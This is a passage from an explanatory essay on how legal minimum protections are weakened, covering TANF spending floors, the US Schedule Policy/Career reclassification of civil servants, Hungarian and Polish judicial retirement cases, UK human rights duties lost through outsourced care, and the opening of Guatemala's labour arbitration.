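States most often justified the practice as a way to build partnerships with private organisations. Of the 25 states, 18 called this somewhat or very important, and four feared losing the partnerships if they could no longer count the spending. But officials in all three states that GAO interviewed said their partnerships existed before they began counting it. HHS replied that a state can work with a food bank without claiming the food bank's spending as its own, which seems right.

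APHSA (2023), the association of state and local human services agencies, has a better argument. States may already count county and city spending, and APHSA sees no reason to treat a charity differently if it is part of the state's plan for meeting local needs. This is persuasive if the rule is meant to guarantee families a certain amount of help, but weaker if it is meant to keep states paying, and HHS has held since 1999 that Congress wanted states to share the cost.

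APHSA also offered a compromise that would let states count private spending only above their minimum. In the example, the state would have to spend the full $100 million itself, so it could no longer replace its own money with charity. It could still report the $30 million surplus to lower its work target.

The states can also point out that they followed a published federal rule. The federal department responsible for enforcing the spending floor made the decision that weakened it. Richie quotes Georgia's chief financial officer for human services as saying the state would reassess its practices if federal law changed.

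### The 2023 proposal

Both parties had already tried and failed to end the practice. In its budgets for 2015 and 2016, the Obama administration asked Congress to ban it, and a House bill of July 2015 would have phased it out.

In October 2023 the Administration for Children and Families, part of HHS, proposed a regulation to stop states from counting cash and in-kind contributions from non-governmental groups toward their required minimum spending. States could still count spending by counties and other public bodies. The agency argued that "expenditures by the State" cannot mean expenditures by charities in the state. This is a look-through rule because it classifies spending by who bore the cost, not by how the state labelled it. The agency had no current data on the source of the money, so it applied the percentages from the 2015 survey to 2021 spending. It estimated that five states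 were using $145.7 million of private spending to reach their minimum.

The Center for Law and Social Policy (CLASP, 2023), an anti-poverty group, supported the exclusion. The agency predicted that states would probably spend more on poor families to fill the gap, but accepted that public spending might not rise. However, of the 25 states that answered a survey question about their plans, eight thought it very or extremely likely that they would find existing state spending they had not counted before. Only two said the same about spending more of their own money. Excluding charity would have made the reported total more accurate, but states could still have filled the gap by counting existing programmes.

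The exclusion was one of seven changes in the proposal, and others were more controversial. One would have set a maximum income for families that states could treat as needy. Another could have stopped states from giving TANF money to pregnancy resource centres, which counsel women who are already pregnant. In January 2024 the House passed a bill to block that change. HHS withdrew the whole package on 14 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The withdrawal notice, the Administration for Children and Families' *Strengthening Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) as a Safety Net* (2025), cites more than 7,000 comments, a need for further public input on what states may spend TANF money on, and a lack of time.

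In the House Ways and Means Committee's *Following House Passage of Legislation to Reverse Biden Administration's Targeting of Pregnancy* (2025), Republicans welcomed the withdrawal. They objected to the threat to pregnancy centres and argued that HHS had no authority to regulate TANF in this way. The second objection had some basis, because the TANF statute forbids federal officials to regulate the states except where it expressly allows them to. HHS had answered that its duty to penalise states for missing the floor gave it the power to define what counts towards it. The withdrawal left that dispute unresolved, and as of May 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed charitable donations among what states may count.

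### A floor in 1994 dollars

Inflation has weakened the floor far more than charity has. Congress set the requirement in 1994 dollars and has never adjusted it for inflation. The Administration for Children and Families puts the floor's real value at about 50 per cent of 1994 spending in one passage and at less than 40 per cent in another. The figures are compatible if the first covers only the fall in the value of the dollar. If a dollar buys half of what it did in 1994, a floor of 75 per cent is worth 37.5 per cent of 1994 spending (0.75 × 0.5), and a floor of 80 per cent is worth 40 per cent.

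In 2024 the states' spending minimums totaled about $10.5 billion. They would have to be roughly twice as high to match their 1994 purchasing power, so inflation has cut what states must spend by about $10 billion a year. That is about seventy times the $145.7 million of charity that the agency estimated states were using to reach their minimums. The decline fits what Hacker calls drift, because prices rose and Congress did not update the rule.

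Many states spend more than the minimum. Together, states generally report about $15 billion a year, so actual effort has fallen less than the minimum has. But they spent nearly $14 billion in 1994, about $27 billion in today's money, and the $15 billion includes any spending by charities or on old programmes that they have added to the count.

One argument for letting the floor shrink is that a state with fewer families to support needs less money. Congress also took its baseline from an exceptionally expensive year, as the number of families on cash welfare peaked at 5.1 million in March 1994. But the rolls shrank much faster than poverty did. The Administration for Children and Families reports that 68 of every 100 poor families received cash assistance in 1996 and only 21 did in 2020, so some of the savings came from reaching fewer of the families in need.

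The rule also favored states that had never spent much, because it based each state's minimum on its 1994 spending. In 2024 it required New York to spend at least $2,463 for each poor child and Mississippi only $131. Adjusting the minimum for inflation would restore its value but preserve that gap.

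## Civil servants and judges moved out of protected status

Some laws protect civil servants and judges so that a president or minister cannot easily fire them for giving unwelcome advice or ruling against the government's wishes. A government that wants to remove them can reclassify them. The US government did this in June 2026, when it declared that about 8,000 career posts influence policy. Hungary and Poland did it by lowering the mandatory retirement age for judges.

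All three governments were bound by ordinary minimum standards rather than bans on backsliding. Congress can amend the American civil service law at any time, and the EU rules that protected the judges did not require governments to maintain any earlier level of protection. The EU's Court of Justice announced a true non-regression rule for judges only in 2021, in a case about Malta.

### The exception in the 1978 act

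Most US federal employees hold career jobs, which they keep when a new president takes office. Only about 4,000 of roughly 2.3 million federal employees were political appointees at the start of the second Trump administration, according to the *Amended Complaint* (2026) from the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower charity suing over the new rule. Congress began protecting career staff in 1883, when it reserved about a tenth of federal posts for people hired on merit. A 1912 law required a good reason for firing them. After the Nixon administration tried to get around these protections, Congress rewrote the system in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978.

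Under the 1978 act, an agency must usually give notice before firing a career employee, and the employee can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a body outside the agency. The act exempts posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character" but does not define those words. A post becomes exempt once the President or the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, determines that it fits them. This comes close to self-classification, because the act limits the executive branch's power to fire people and the President runs that branch.

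In October 2020 President Trump used the exception to create Schedule F, a new list of career posts outside the normal protections. Agencies had hardly begun to use it when President Biden revoked it in 2021. In April 2024 OPM tried to prevent its return with a regulation that limited the exception to political appointees. Trump revived the list on his first day back in office, in January 2025, under the name Schedule Policy/Career.

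OPM's February 2026 final rule added the new schedule to the civil service regulations and repealed the 2024 regulation. More than 40,000 people and organisations had commented on the proposal, and about 94 per cent of the comments opposed it, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees*. The repeal was an open change, but the reclassification took place under the 1978 act without any change to its text.

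### How a post moves and what its holder loses

The head of an agency asks OPM to recommend a post for the schedule and explains in writing why it qualifies. The President then decides and lists the post in an executive order. Neither the employee nor the agency head can appeal. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Holds Broad Power Over Which Federal Jobs Lose Protections* (2026) points out that the rule sets no limit on the number of posts. OPM also wrote in the rule that agency heads may revise job duties at any time to make a post policy-related. Similarly, a manufacturer could have moved a dishwasher into the unregulated class by rewriting its manual.

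The administration reads the exception broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) quotes an interpretation that covers "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" proposed regulations and other unpublished policy proposals. Taken literally, that would include an assistant who emails a draft regulation to colleagues.

| | Most career employees | Schedule Policy/Career |
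|---|---|---|
| Firing, demotion or long suspension | Notice, then an appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board | No statutory notice and no appeal to the board |
| Retaliation against whistleblowers | The independent Office of Special Counsel investigates | The employing agency investigates |
| Hiring | On merit, with preference for veterans | The same |
| Mass layoffs | Special procedures apply | The same |

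Reclassification also moves enforcement of employees' protections from an outside body to the agency that employs them. The law that bans retaliation, nepotism and political discrimination in federal employment excludes the same "policy" posts, so the Office of Special Counsel no longer covers an employee who enters the schedule. An executive order and the new rule forbid the same abuses, but OPM says that the employing agencies will enforce the ban. Whistleblower complaints go to the agency's own general counsel, according to Defense One (2026). An employee who reports wrongdoing by the head of an agency would have to rely on a lawyer who works for that head.

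OPM replies that it has preserved the protections, given agencies a model policy and promised to check that they comply. Its officials also say that employees can still sue in federal court if they believe an agency's discipline was discriminatory or retaliatory. That is a real safeguard, but a lawsuit is likely to be a slower and more expensive way to get an investigation than a complaint to an investigative body.

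Smaller changes also favour the employer. Under the order that reclassified the posts, a fired employee gets no severance pay if the agency's written notice gives misconduct or poor performance as the reason, and the employee cannot ask the board to check whether that reason is true. Employees do not automatically lose union representation, but OPM director Scott Kupor (2026), in *Initial Implementing Guidance for Schedule Policy/Career Final Rule*, tells agencies to ask the federal labour relations authority whether people in policy-making posts may remain in a bargaining unit.

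### The dispute over what Congress meant

The government argues from the statute that Congress exempted posts of a certain character, let the President or OPM decide which posts qualify, and did not limit the exemption to political appointees. Kupor argues that Congress did this deliberately, so that people with real influence over policy could not use lengthy removal procedures to avoid answering to the elected President.

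The government also argues from democracy, and this is the stronger part of its case. Voters choose a president partly for his policies, and a senior official who quietly blocks a lawful policy overrules those voters. The White House's order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believed they could remove a seriously poor performer. These supervisors may be partly wrong, but a manager who thinks firing is impossible won't try it.

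The critics read the same words as a term of art for political appointees. In 1953 President Eisenhower created Schedule C for these appointees, whose posts he described as "confidential or policy-determining". The Civil Service Commission of the time said he wanted to separate career jobs from jobs that should change hands with the administration. The Government Accountability Project argues that Congress borrowed this language in 1978 to refer to the same people. But the new schedule covers posts "not normally subject to change as a result of a Presidential transition". The critics say this description proves that the posts fall outside the exception.

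The history favours the critics, but the text alone is more open to the government's reading. Neither side can cite a Supreme Court decision that defines the phrase. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. It is uncertain how that decision applies to a reading that the President adopts in an executive order.

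Critics also fear that the schedule will bring back political patronage. The rule prohibits loyalty tests and political discrimination, and the posts remain career jobs. But a White House fact sheet, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Unions condemn Trump order making federal workers 'at-will' employees*, lists "subversion of presidential directives" among the grounds for removal. If an official warns that a directive is illegal, a superior might call the warning subversion even if the official meant it as advice. Before the change, the board could have settled that dispute.

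### From 50,000 posts to 8,000

OPM estimated in February 2026 that Schedule Policy/Career might cover 50,000 people, about 2 per cent of the federal workforce. On 3 June Trump signed Executive Order 14410, which moved about 8,000 posts into the schedule, still twice the number of political appointees. The change took effect the same day, and agencies had a week to notify those affected. Five days later, *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (Kupor, 2026) gave agencies further guidance, including a sample termination notice.

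The government can fairly say that it concentrated on senior staff. A White House official told reporters that almost all the posts were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the general pay scale, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*. The Justice Department excluded most of its frontline litigators. But Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tightens Grip on Federal Workers Even in Scaled-Back Form* (2026) reports that the 229-page list also includes epidemiologists, nutritionists, a supervisory biologist, and lawyers who help immigration judges with legal research. An outsider would need to know what the holder of a post does, beyond the job title, to judge whether it fits the exception, since a senior biologist at the Environmental Protection Agency may well shape policy.

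Wagner (2026), in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*, found that limited public documentation had made it hard to work out the true scope of the Schedule F order. More than 50 Democratic lawmakers asked for more information in July.

A senior official said in June that there were no plans to add more posts to Schedule P/C. By August the State Department was looking for more posts to convert, according to *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026). The same month, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (Wagner, 2026) reported that agencies were advertising jobs as part of the schedule or planned for it. The schedule is not supposed to be used for mass layoffs. General staff cuts are a separate problem, and they can leave an agency with nobody to review the output of its AI systems.

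### The lawsuits and the choice of who decides

OPM's rule makes the President, rather than OPM, responsible for placing posts in the schedule, so the placements are harder to challenge. A court can strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, as the Fifth Circuit did with the dishwasher repeal. The President is not an agency under that act, so courts probably can't review his orders on this ground.

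An earlier case, *NTEU v. Horner*, shows the kind of scrutiny the government may have avoided. The federal appeals court in Washington examined OPM's decision to move some posts out of the competitive service, the part of government that normally hires by competition. The court found that OPM had not supported its claim that new hiring exams would cost too much, and ruled the move arbitrary. It held that exceptions must be, in the statute's words, "necessary" for "conditions of good administration". The June 2026 order repeats those words and applies them to all 8,000 posts in a single sentence.

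A court that looked only at labels would probably accept that sentence, because the President made the determination the act requires. If the court considered effects, it would ask what the people in these posts do and whether moving them was actually necessary.

No court has chosen between these approaches for the new schedule. The National Treasury Employees Union sued on the day Trump revived it in January 2025, and two other groups of plaintiffs followed within weeks. In the Maryland case, the government argued that the suit was premature because it attacked a policy that "has not been—and may never be—enforced". All three cases paused while OPM finished its rule. The posts had moved by the time the union could file a complaint against actual placements on 17 June 2026, about 17 months after it first sued.

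The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which tracks the cases, listed no relief for any of the plaintiffs in its autumn 2026 updates. The government has moved to dismiss both Washington cases for lack of jurisdiction. In the Clearinghouse's record of the Maryland case, the plaintiffs were still waiting for permission to file a new complaint. The Government Accountability Project has asked to submit statements from seven affected employees under pseudonyms, and the government opposes the request.

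The administration has also fired some employees by relying directly on Article II of the Constitution, which gives the President executive power. In October 2026 Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, held that such firings violated the civil service law and the separation of powers (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026). The ruling does not decide whether the schedule is lawful, but it weakens a fallback argument in OPM's rule that the Constitution limits how far Congress can protect officials with substantial policy-making authority from the President.

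### Hungary's judges

Until the end of 2011, Hungarian judges could work to the age of 70. Viktor Orbán's government, which had the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution, then lowered their retirement age to the general pension age of 62. Judges who had already reached 62 had to leave by the end of June 2012, and those who turned 62 during the year had to leave by the end of December. Counts of the judges affected that year range from about 230 to 270, under a tenth of the judiciary. Many were senior judges who ran courts, so their departures created vacancies to be filled under the government's new system for appointing court presidents.

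The rule applied to every judge of the same age, whatever their politics. Hungary said it wanted one retirement age for the whole public sector and more openings for young lawyers. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, sued Hungary for age discrimination under the EU directive against discrimination at work. It did not ask the Court of Justice to rule on judicial independence.

In *Commission v Hungary* (C-286/12), decided in November 2012, the Court accepted that both aims could be legitimate and then checked whether the law served them. Hungary was about to raise the general pension age gradually from 62 to 65 over eight years. Other workers therefore had years to prepare for a three-year increase, but the retirement age for judges fell by eight years with only months of notice. The law also removed eight years' worth of judges at once, after which turnover would slow down again,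 so it would not produce a steady flow of young judges. The Court ruled that the law breached the directive.

The court looked through the law's stated aims to its effects, but it considered the effects on older workers and not on the judiciary. The remedy was correspondingly narrow. In March 2013 Hungary passed a new law that set the retirement age at 65 and phased it in over ten years. Judges who had lost their posts could return or take a year's salary as compensation. Those who had run a court could get that position back only if nobody else had filled it.

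Only a minority returned to the bench, probably between a fifth and a third. Some may have preferred retirement with a year's pay, so the number who returned does not measure how many wanted their jobs back. But the government had replaced much of the senior judiciary, and losing the case did not reverse that.

Hungary's Constitutional Court had struck down the law earlier, in July 2012. Its ruling did not cancel the orders dismissing individual judges, so each judge had to sue separately to be reinstated.

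### Poland's Supreme Court

Poland's governing party, Law and Justice, lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65 in a law that took effect in April 2018. The change applied to sitting judges and affected 27 of the 72 then on the court. One of them was the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose six-year constitutional term had not ended. A judge over 65 could ask the President of Poland for three more years, and later for another three. The law gave the President no criteria for deciding, did not require reasons and allowed no appeal.

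Poland defended the law much as Hungary had, citing the general pension age and the court's age balance. It also argued that organising its courts was a national responsibility. Unlike in the Hungarian case, the Commission argued that the law violated judicial independence, relying on Article 19 of the Treaty on European Union, which requires member states to provide effective judicial protection.

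The Court of Justice agreed in *Commission v Poland* (C-619/18), in June 2019. It pointed out that ordinary Polish workers could retire at the pension age but did not have to, whereas the judges had to leave unless Poland's President let them stay. The Court doubted that the stated aims were the real ones, because the law removed such a large share of the Supreme Court, including its First President, and let Poland's President choose whom to keep. It found that the power to grant extensions was also a breach in itself, because a judge nearing 65 would have a reason to please the President.

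The Polish ruling went further than the Hungarian one because it examined the retirement rule's effect on the court as an institution. Governments sometimes need to change retirement ages, and an effects-based test makes it harder for them to predict which changes a court will accept. The Court dealt with this partly by focusing on features that anyone can check, such as the lack of a transition for sitting judges and the President's unlimited discretion.

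### The rule against regression in *Repubblika*

Neither judgment made it unlawful in itself to lower an existing protection. The Court of Justice did so in April 2021 in *Repubblika* (C-896/19). Repubblika, a Maltese rule-of-law association, had challenged Malta's system for appointing judges, arguing that the prime minister's decisive power over appointments left judges dependent on the government.

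The Court based its rule on three articles of the Treaty on European Union. A country can join the EU only if it respects the Union's common values (Article 49), which include the rule of law (Article 2). Independent courts give effect to the rule of law (Article 19). After joining, a member state therefore may not amend its laws in a way that reduces the protection of the rule of law, and in particular may not adopt rules that undermine judicial independence.

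Malta still won because its system for appointing judges had become more protective since it joined the EU in 2004, so there was no regression. At accession, the prime minister had almost a free hand in choosing judges. In 2016 Malta created a committee to assess candidates, and a prime minister who ignored its advice had to explain why in public.

Judges derived this non-regression rule from a treaty whose drafters did not write one, so its baseline is unclear. If the baseline is the level of protection at accession, a country that joined with weak courts could undo later improvements. If each improvement raises the baseline, as with US appliance standards, Malta could not abolish its committee without an equally good replacement. The reasoning is also hard to apply to the EU's six founding members, which never had to apply to join. And because the Court referred to rules that "undermine"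 independence, a state might argue that a small step back from a generous system does not undermine it.

Article 19's requirements apply separately, so a state with a low baseline still has to meet a common minimum. The rule is also easier to invoke than the labour clause in the EU–UK treaty, which only the two parties can enforce. Repubblika, for example, sued in a Maltese court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

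### The cost of a late remedy

Poland's judges did much better than Hungary's, mainly because the Court acted faster. The Commission sued Poland in early October 2018 and asked for an emergency order. The Court granted one on 19 October, about three and a half months after the judges had been due to leave. It told Poland to suspend the law, reinstate the judges and not name a new court president. More than 20 judges went back to work, and Poland then passed a law that treated their service as uninterrupted. In the Hungarian case, the Commission asked for a fast judgment but not an emergency order, and the judges kept leaving while the Court deliberated.

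| | People affected | First effective order or ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | About 230 to 270 judges in 2012 | Judgment in November 2012, new law in March 2013 | A minority returned, and filled leadership posts stayed filled |
| Poland | 27 of 72 Supreme Court judges in 2018 | Emergency order in October 2018 | More than 20 judges returned within months |
| United States | About 8,000 career posts in June 2026 | None in the autumn 2026 case records | The posts remain in the schedule |

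A court that issues an emergency order suspending a law before a full hearing may block a reform that later proves lawful, and the elected government cannot recover the lost time. In Poland this risk was small, because keeping a few judges in office for another year would have done the government little harm, while replacing them would have been hard to undo.

Unlike the judges, the American employees keep their jobs when they are reclassified. A court could restore their protections in a single ruling. It could also order agencies to rehire people fired under the schedule, although some would have found other work by then. But an official who can be fired at will may stop objecting long before anyone is fired, and a later ruling cannot recover the advice the official withheld.

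## British care homes: human rights duties lost when care was contracted out

People can also lose a protection without being reclassified, when somebody else takes over their care. British councils used to place many frail older people in homes the councils ran, but they now pay companies and charities to provide much of this care. In 2007 the country's highest court ruled that a company running a home under such a contract had no duty to its residents under the Human Rights Act.

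The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people enforce the European Convention on Human Rights in British courts. Section 6 makes it unlawful for a public authority to breach a Convention right. Councils, police forces and government departments are "core" authorities, and the Act binds them in everything they do. The Act also covers "any person certain of whose functions are functions of a public nature", which lawyers call a hybrid authority. A hybrid authority must respect Convention rights except when the particular act is private. For instance, a company that runs a prison owes the duty when it disciplines a prisoner but not when it orders stationery. Parliament did not define "functions of a public nature".

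The duty in section 6 is an ordinary minimum. Residents of council care homes in Havering, in east London, argued for a stronger duty when the council decided to transfer their homes to private firms. They said the transfer itself would breach Article 8 of the Convention, the right to respect for private life, family and home, because they would lose their direct claims against their carers. In *Johnson & Ors v London Borough of Havering & Ors* (2007) the Court of Appeal answered that Article 8 does not oblige the state to maintain a particular level of protection once it has provided it. If it did, the court reasoned, any privatisation of a service that engaged Convention rights would be unlawful.

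### Why councils turned to private homes

A 1948 welfare law required councils to house people who needed care and could not get it otherwise. Councils could use care homes run by themselves, another council or a charity, but not by a private company. There were never enough places. Many older people moved into private care homes at social security's expense, and no professional checked whether they needed such costly care. A 1990 law gave councils much of that social security budget and the job of assessing each person. From April 1993, it also let them buy places from private firms.

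This happened five years before Parliament passed the Human Rights Act, so councils did not start contracting out to escape it. Later transfers had ordinary reasons too. Havering wanted better facilities for residents and staff, and the national inspectorate had raised concerns about standards in some of the council's own homes. In *Contracting Out, Opting Out*, Peck describes the motives for more recent outsourcing of health and social care as unclear and mixed, and lists funding, a belief in consumer choice and unmet demand.

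Avoiding legal duties may still have been a minor attraction of contracting out. Lord Neuberger, one of the judges in the 2007 case, accepted that councils might contract out some services partly to avoid constraints that private operators do not face. The loss of human rights duties was foreseeable. Peck quotes Birkinshaw, Harden and Lewis, who warned in 1990 that Britons might one day get a bill of rights only to find that private bodies had largely replaced the public bodies it applied to.

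### The decision in *YL*

The resident in the 2007 case, whom the courts called YL, was 84 and had Alzheimer's disease. She lived in a nursing home owned by Southern Cross Healthcare, which had about 29,000 care beds. Local authorities funded roughly 80 per cent of those beds. Birmingham City Council paid most of YL's £478 weekly fee, her daughter paid £35 of it, and the National Health Service (NHS) added about £130 for nursing.

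In June 2006 the company gave YL 28 days' notice to leave, citing complaints about how her husband and daughter behaved on visits, which the family disputed. A psychiatrist reported that moving her would certainly make her condition worse. The Official Solicitor, who acts for people unable to conduct their own cases, argued that evicting her would breach Article 8. The company withdrew the notice after the council agreed to pay for supervised visits. The courts still decided whether the Act bound the company, because the answer affected many thousands of other residents.

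In *YL v Birmingham City Council and others* (2007), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided by three votes to two that Southern Cross did not owe human rights duties to residents whose care the council had contracted out to it. Lord Scott described the company as a business that sold a service at a commercial price, could turn residents away and had no special powers over them. He thought providing care under contract no more made a firm a public authority than cleaning a council building did. He asked whether a duty that followed every contract would also bind a company that supplied lifeguards to a municipal swimming pool, or each nurse in a care home.

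Lord Mance relied on the wording of the 1948 law, which since 1972 had required councils to "make arrangements for providing" accommodation. In his view, Birmingham performed its public duty when it arranged YL's place, and the care that followed was private. A council that runs its own home must respect Convention rights only because the Human Rights Act binds councils in everything they do, not because care is a public function.

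He also worried that if the Act protected only the residents whom councils had placed in a home, people who paid their own fees would have weaker rights than their neighbours. A company that had to close a wing might then favour the residents who could sue it.

Lord Neuberger gave particular weight to the fact that a care home, unlike a company that runs a prison, has no coercive legal powers over its residents. He acknowledged that the statute gave little guidance, because the phrase "functions of a public nature" is so imprecise that judges look for a policy behind it and tend to find the one they already prefer.

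### The dissent: let the function decide

Lord Bingham and Baroness Hale would have applied a look-through rule. Bingham reasoned that Parliament wanted frail people to receive care and did not mind who provided it. He thought the Act should bind a company that, by arrangement with a council, did work that would plainly be a public function if the council did it. Hale asked whether the state had taken responsibility for the task in the public interest, and at public expense if need be. She found that care for people like YL met these conditions, and called the distinction between arranging care and providing it "artificial and legalistic".

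Hale could answer some of Lord Scott's examples. She thought that supplying goods or laundry to a home might well not be a public function, but that serving individual members of the public at public expense was different. It is unclear whether the lifeguards in his examples would perform a public function under this distinction, since they also look after members of the public at public expense.

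The bill's history supported the dissenters. A 1997 government paper listed privatised utilities among the companies the bill would cover, and the minister in charge told the Commons that the definition had to allow for companies and charities that had taken over public functions. The government also joined the case on YL's side. Lord Mance disregarded the statements in Parliament because an earlier ruling barred judges from using them to interpret this section.

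His best textual argument came from the Freedom of Information Act 2000. It lets a minister extend the act to anyone who appears to exercise functions of a public nature, and separately to anyone contracted by a public authority to provide a service that is one of the authority's functions. Parliament evidently knew how to include contractors when it wanted to. A statute from 2000 is weak evidence of what Parliament meant in 1998, but its wording on contractors is a useful model for anyone drafting a minimum standard that should still apply after outsourcing.

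### What the residents lost

The majority thought the loss was small, for three reasons. Residents kept their Convention rights against the council, which had to take steps to protect them. Birmingham's contract required Southern Cross staff to respect Convention rights, and YL's own agreement incorporated that term, so she could have sued the company for breach of contract. National standards for care homes also ran to more than 91 pages, and in the Havering case the Court of Appeal found that such rules went well beyond anything Article 8 would add to daily care.

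These substitutes have gaps. Lord Mance acknowledged that in some placements the only contract is between the council and the home, so the resident is not a party to it. A claim against the council is also harder to make, since the resident would have to argue what the council should have done to stop someone else. The Havering residents pointed out that a council must respect their homes when it decides to close a care home or move its residents, while a private owner outside the Act need not. This was probably the largest practical loss, because the earlier British cases had mostly concerned closures and evictions.

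Neither court compared how council homes and private homes treated people, so the cases establish that some residents lost a legal remedy, not that they received worse care. Residents whose council home passed to a private operator lost their direct claim under the Act against whoever ran the home, although the wording of section 6 had not changed. Those who went straight into a private home had never had such a claim.

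### Two repairs and the *Sammut* case

The government responded to *YL* with section 145 of the Health and Social Care Act 2008. According to the official notes, ministers had always meant the Human Rights Act to cover private homes working under council contracts. From 1 December 2008, about 17 months after the ruling, any care home that looked after someone under named provisions of the welfare laws counted as performing a public function. Parliament did not change the general phrase that had been in dispute.

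Section 73 of the Care Act 2014 replaced this provision on 1 April 2015 and added personal care in people's own homes. Section 73 applies only if a public body arranges or pays for the care under a power listed in a table. For English councils, the table lists six sections of the Care Act but not section 117 of the Mental Health Act 1983, under which health bodies and councils provide aftercare to people who have left compulsory detention in hospital.

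Paul Sammut, who had schizophrenia, received that kind of aftercare. In February 2018 he moved from a secure hospital to a home run by a private company, Next Steps. According to the British Institute of Human Rights explainer *The Human Rights Act & Outsourcing Public Services*, the city council, the local health commissioners and NHS England jointly paid for his care. The door was locked and a secure fence surrounded the site. Except for a short time at the start, he was confined without legal authorisation, although the company appears to have applied for it. He died in April 2019 of pneumonia and a blocked intestine related to the side effects of an antipsychotic drug.

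His estate sued Next Steps and an NHS trust. In 2024 the High Court rejected the human rights claims against the company. Judge Bird found that it was simply carrying on a business for profit, as Southern Cross had been. The family relied on an earlier ruling that a private psychiatric hospital performs a public function when it detains patients compulsorily. According to a summary by Kings Chambers, a group of barristers, the judge held that this ruling did not apply because Next Steps, unlike the hospital, had no statutory powers of detention.

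So a company that locks someone in under a statute owes human rights duties, but one that does so without legal authority may not. The judge replied, logically, that the estate's separate claim for false imprisonment depended on Next Steps having no power to detain. But this is a poor test for a right to liberty, because it rules out the human rights claim where the confinement has the least legal basis.

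Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Outsourcing and the Human Rights Act 1998* points out that the same care would have fallen under section 73 if the council had funded it through the Care Act. It suggests that some people might call the outcome a "funding fluke". The estate's negligence claim against Next Steps continued after the ruling, and the judge did not decide the human rights claims against the NHS trust.

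### The third repair and the next gap

Section 51 of the Mental Health Act 2025 closed the gap that *Sammut* exposed. It came into force on 6 April 2026, almost seven years after Sammut's death. The section covers aftercare under section 117. It also covers the assessment and treatment of hospital in-patients for mental disorder, if an NHS body arranges or pays for it.

| In force | Provision | Care it brought under the Act | Care it left to the general test |
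|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | Section 145, Health and Social Care Act 2008 | Care homes working under named welfare provisions | Personal care at home, mental health aftercare |
| April 2015 | Section 73, Care Act 2014 | The same kind of care home place, and personal care at home | Mental health aftercare, care funded only by the NHS |
| April 2026 | Section 51, Mental Health Act 2025 | Mental health aftercare, NHS-funded in-patient mental health treatment | Other care funded only by the NHS, asylum housing |

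An earlier amendment, which the Labour peer Baroness Keeley put to the House of Lords in April 2025, also covered people deprived of their liberty in connection with a mental disorder, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Bill [HL]* (2025). Section 51 does not list them separately, so a person with dementia whom the NHS places behind a locked door in a private nursing home still seems to have no automatic claim against the home.

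Each statutory fix lists services or funding powers, so it protects only the people its drafters thought of. Parliament learns of an omission when somebody loses a case. Section 117 was missing from the Care Act's table for nine years before *Sammut*, and Lucy Series told a parliamentary committee that "none of us understood this until Mr Sammut's case". She thought NHS-funded hospices, private children's homes and some schools might be the next services found to be left out.

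The Scottish courts reached a result similar to *YL* in a case about housing for asylum seekers. The Home Office paid Serco, a private company, to house Shakar Ali in Glasgow. After Ali's asylum claim failed, Serco changed the locks without going to court. A Scottish judge ruled in 2019 that Serco was acting in place of central government and that the Human Rights Act bound it. The appeal court reversed this ruling because it found that Serco was only performing a contract, and the UK Supreme Court refused to hear the case.

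Peck also lists mental health care in prisons and immigration detention as gaps. The prison example is weaker, since all sides in *YL* agreed that a privately run prison performs public functions. In a 2022 case about a prisoner's death, a judge refused to strike out a human rights claim against the security company G4S. But that decision left the question open, and section 51 does not cover treatment given inside a prison.

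Peck wants Parliament to treat all mental health care that the state commissions as a public function. Protection would then no longer depend on particular funding powers, but the change would still cover only one sector and would not have helped Ali. Lists do make the law clearer, because a care company can read section 73 and tell whether it has human rights duties, which the general test has never allowed. A law could keep the list as definite examples and add a general rule for everything else. The drafters of section 51 took a small step in this direction. Their rule applies "to the extent that it would not otherwise be so regarded", which makes it harder to argue that these services were private until Parliament named them.

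### *Costello-Roberts* and the duty that stays with the state

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against states under the Convention, had considered a related problem in *Costello-Roberts v United Kingdom* (1993). The headmaster of a private school had beaten a boy with a slipper. The British government argued that its law already protected pupils by banning immoderate punishment. The court held that the state could still be responsible, because it could not "absolve itself from responsibility by delegating its obligations to private bodies or individuals". But it ruled in Britain's favour because it did not think the beating was severe enough to breach the Convention.

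Lord Mance explained in the House of Lords that the judgment could mean either that a state must regulate and supervise private schools properly, or that it is responsible for whatever a school does in its central role as an educator, however good the supervision. In a later case about a private psychiatric clinic in Germany, the Strasbourg court took the first view. Mance did not think that either reading made a care home a public authority.

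Under *Costello-Roberts* the state keeps the duty, while the dissenters in *YL* would also have placed it on a company performing a public function. The two approaches are compatible, and Lord Bingham expected that a council and a contractor could both be liable. If the duty stays with the public body, the injured person need not prove that the contractor's work is a public function. But if that body has only a duty to supervise, it can defend itself by showing that it supervised reasonably. A duty on the contractor binds whoever controls the person's daily life, or whoever runs the software in the case of Medicare's contractors, but a court then has to decide which functions are public. The appeal court accepted that the Home Office still owed Ali human rights duties, but Ali had no such protection against Serco, which had changed the locks.

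## Guatemala's labour laws: rules kept but not enforced

Guatemalan law forbids employers to fire workers for organising a union and requires judges to order the reinstatement of workers fired for this reason. Judges issued the orders, but some employers ignored them for years and nobody made them comply. The United States took Guatemala to arbitration over this. *Leveraging Trade Agreements for Labor Law Enforcement* (Paiement, 2018) identifies the case as the first labour complaint to go to arbitration under a free trade agreement. The United States lost in June 2017, even though the arbitrators agreed that Guatemala had failed to enforce its law at eight workplaces.

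### The labour chapter of CAFTA-DR

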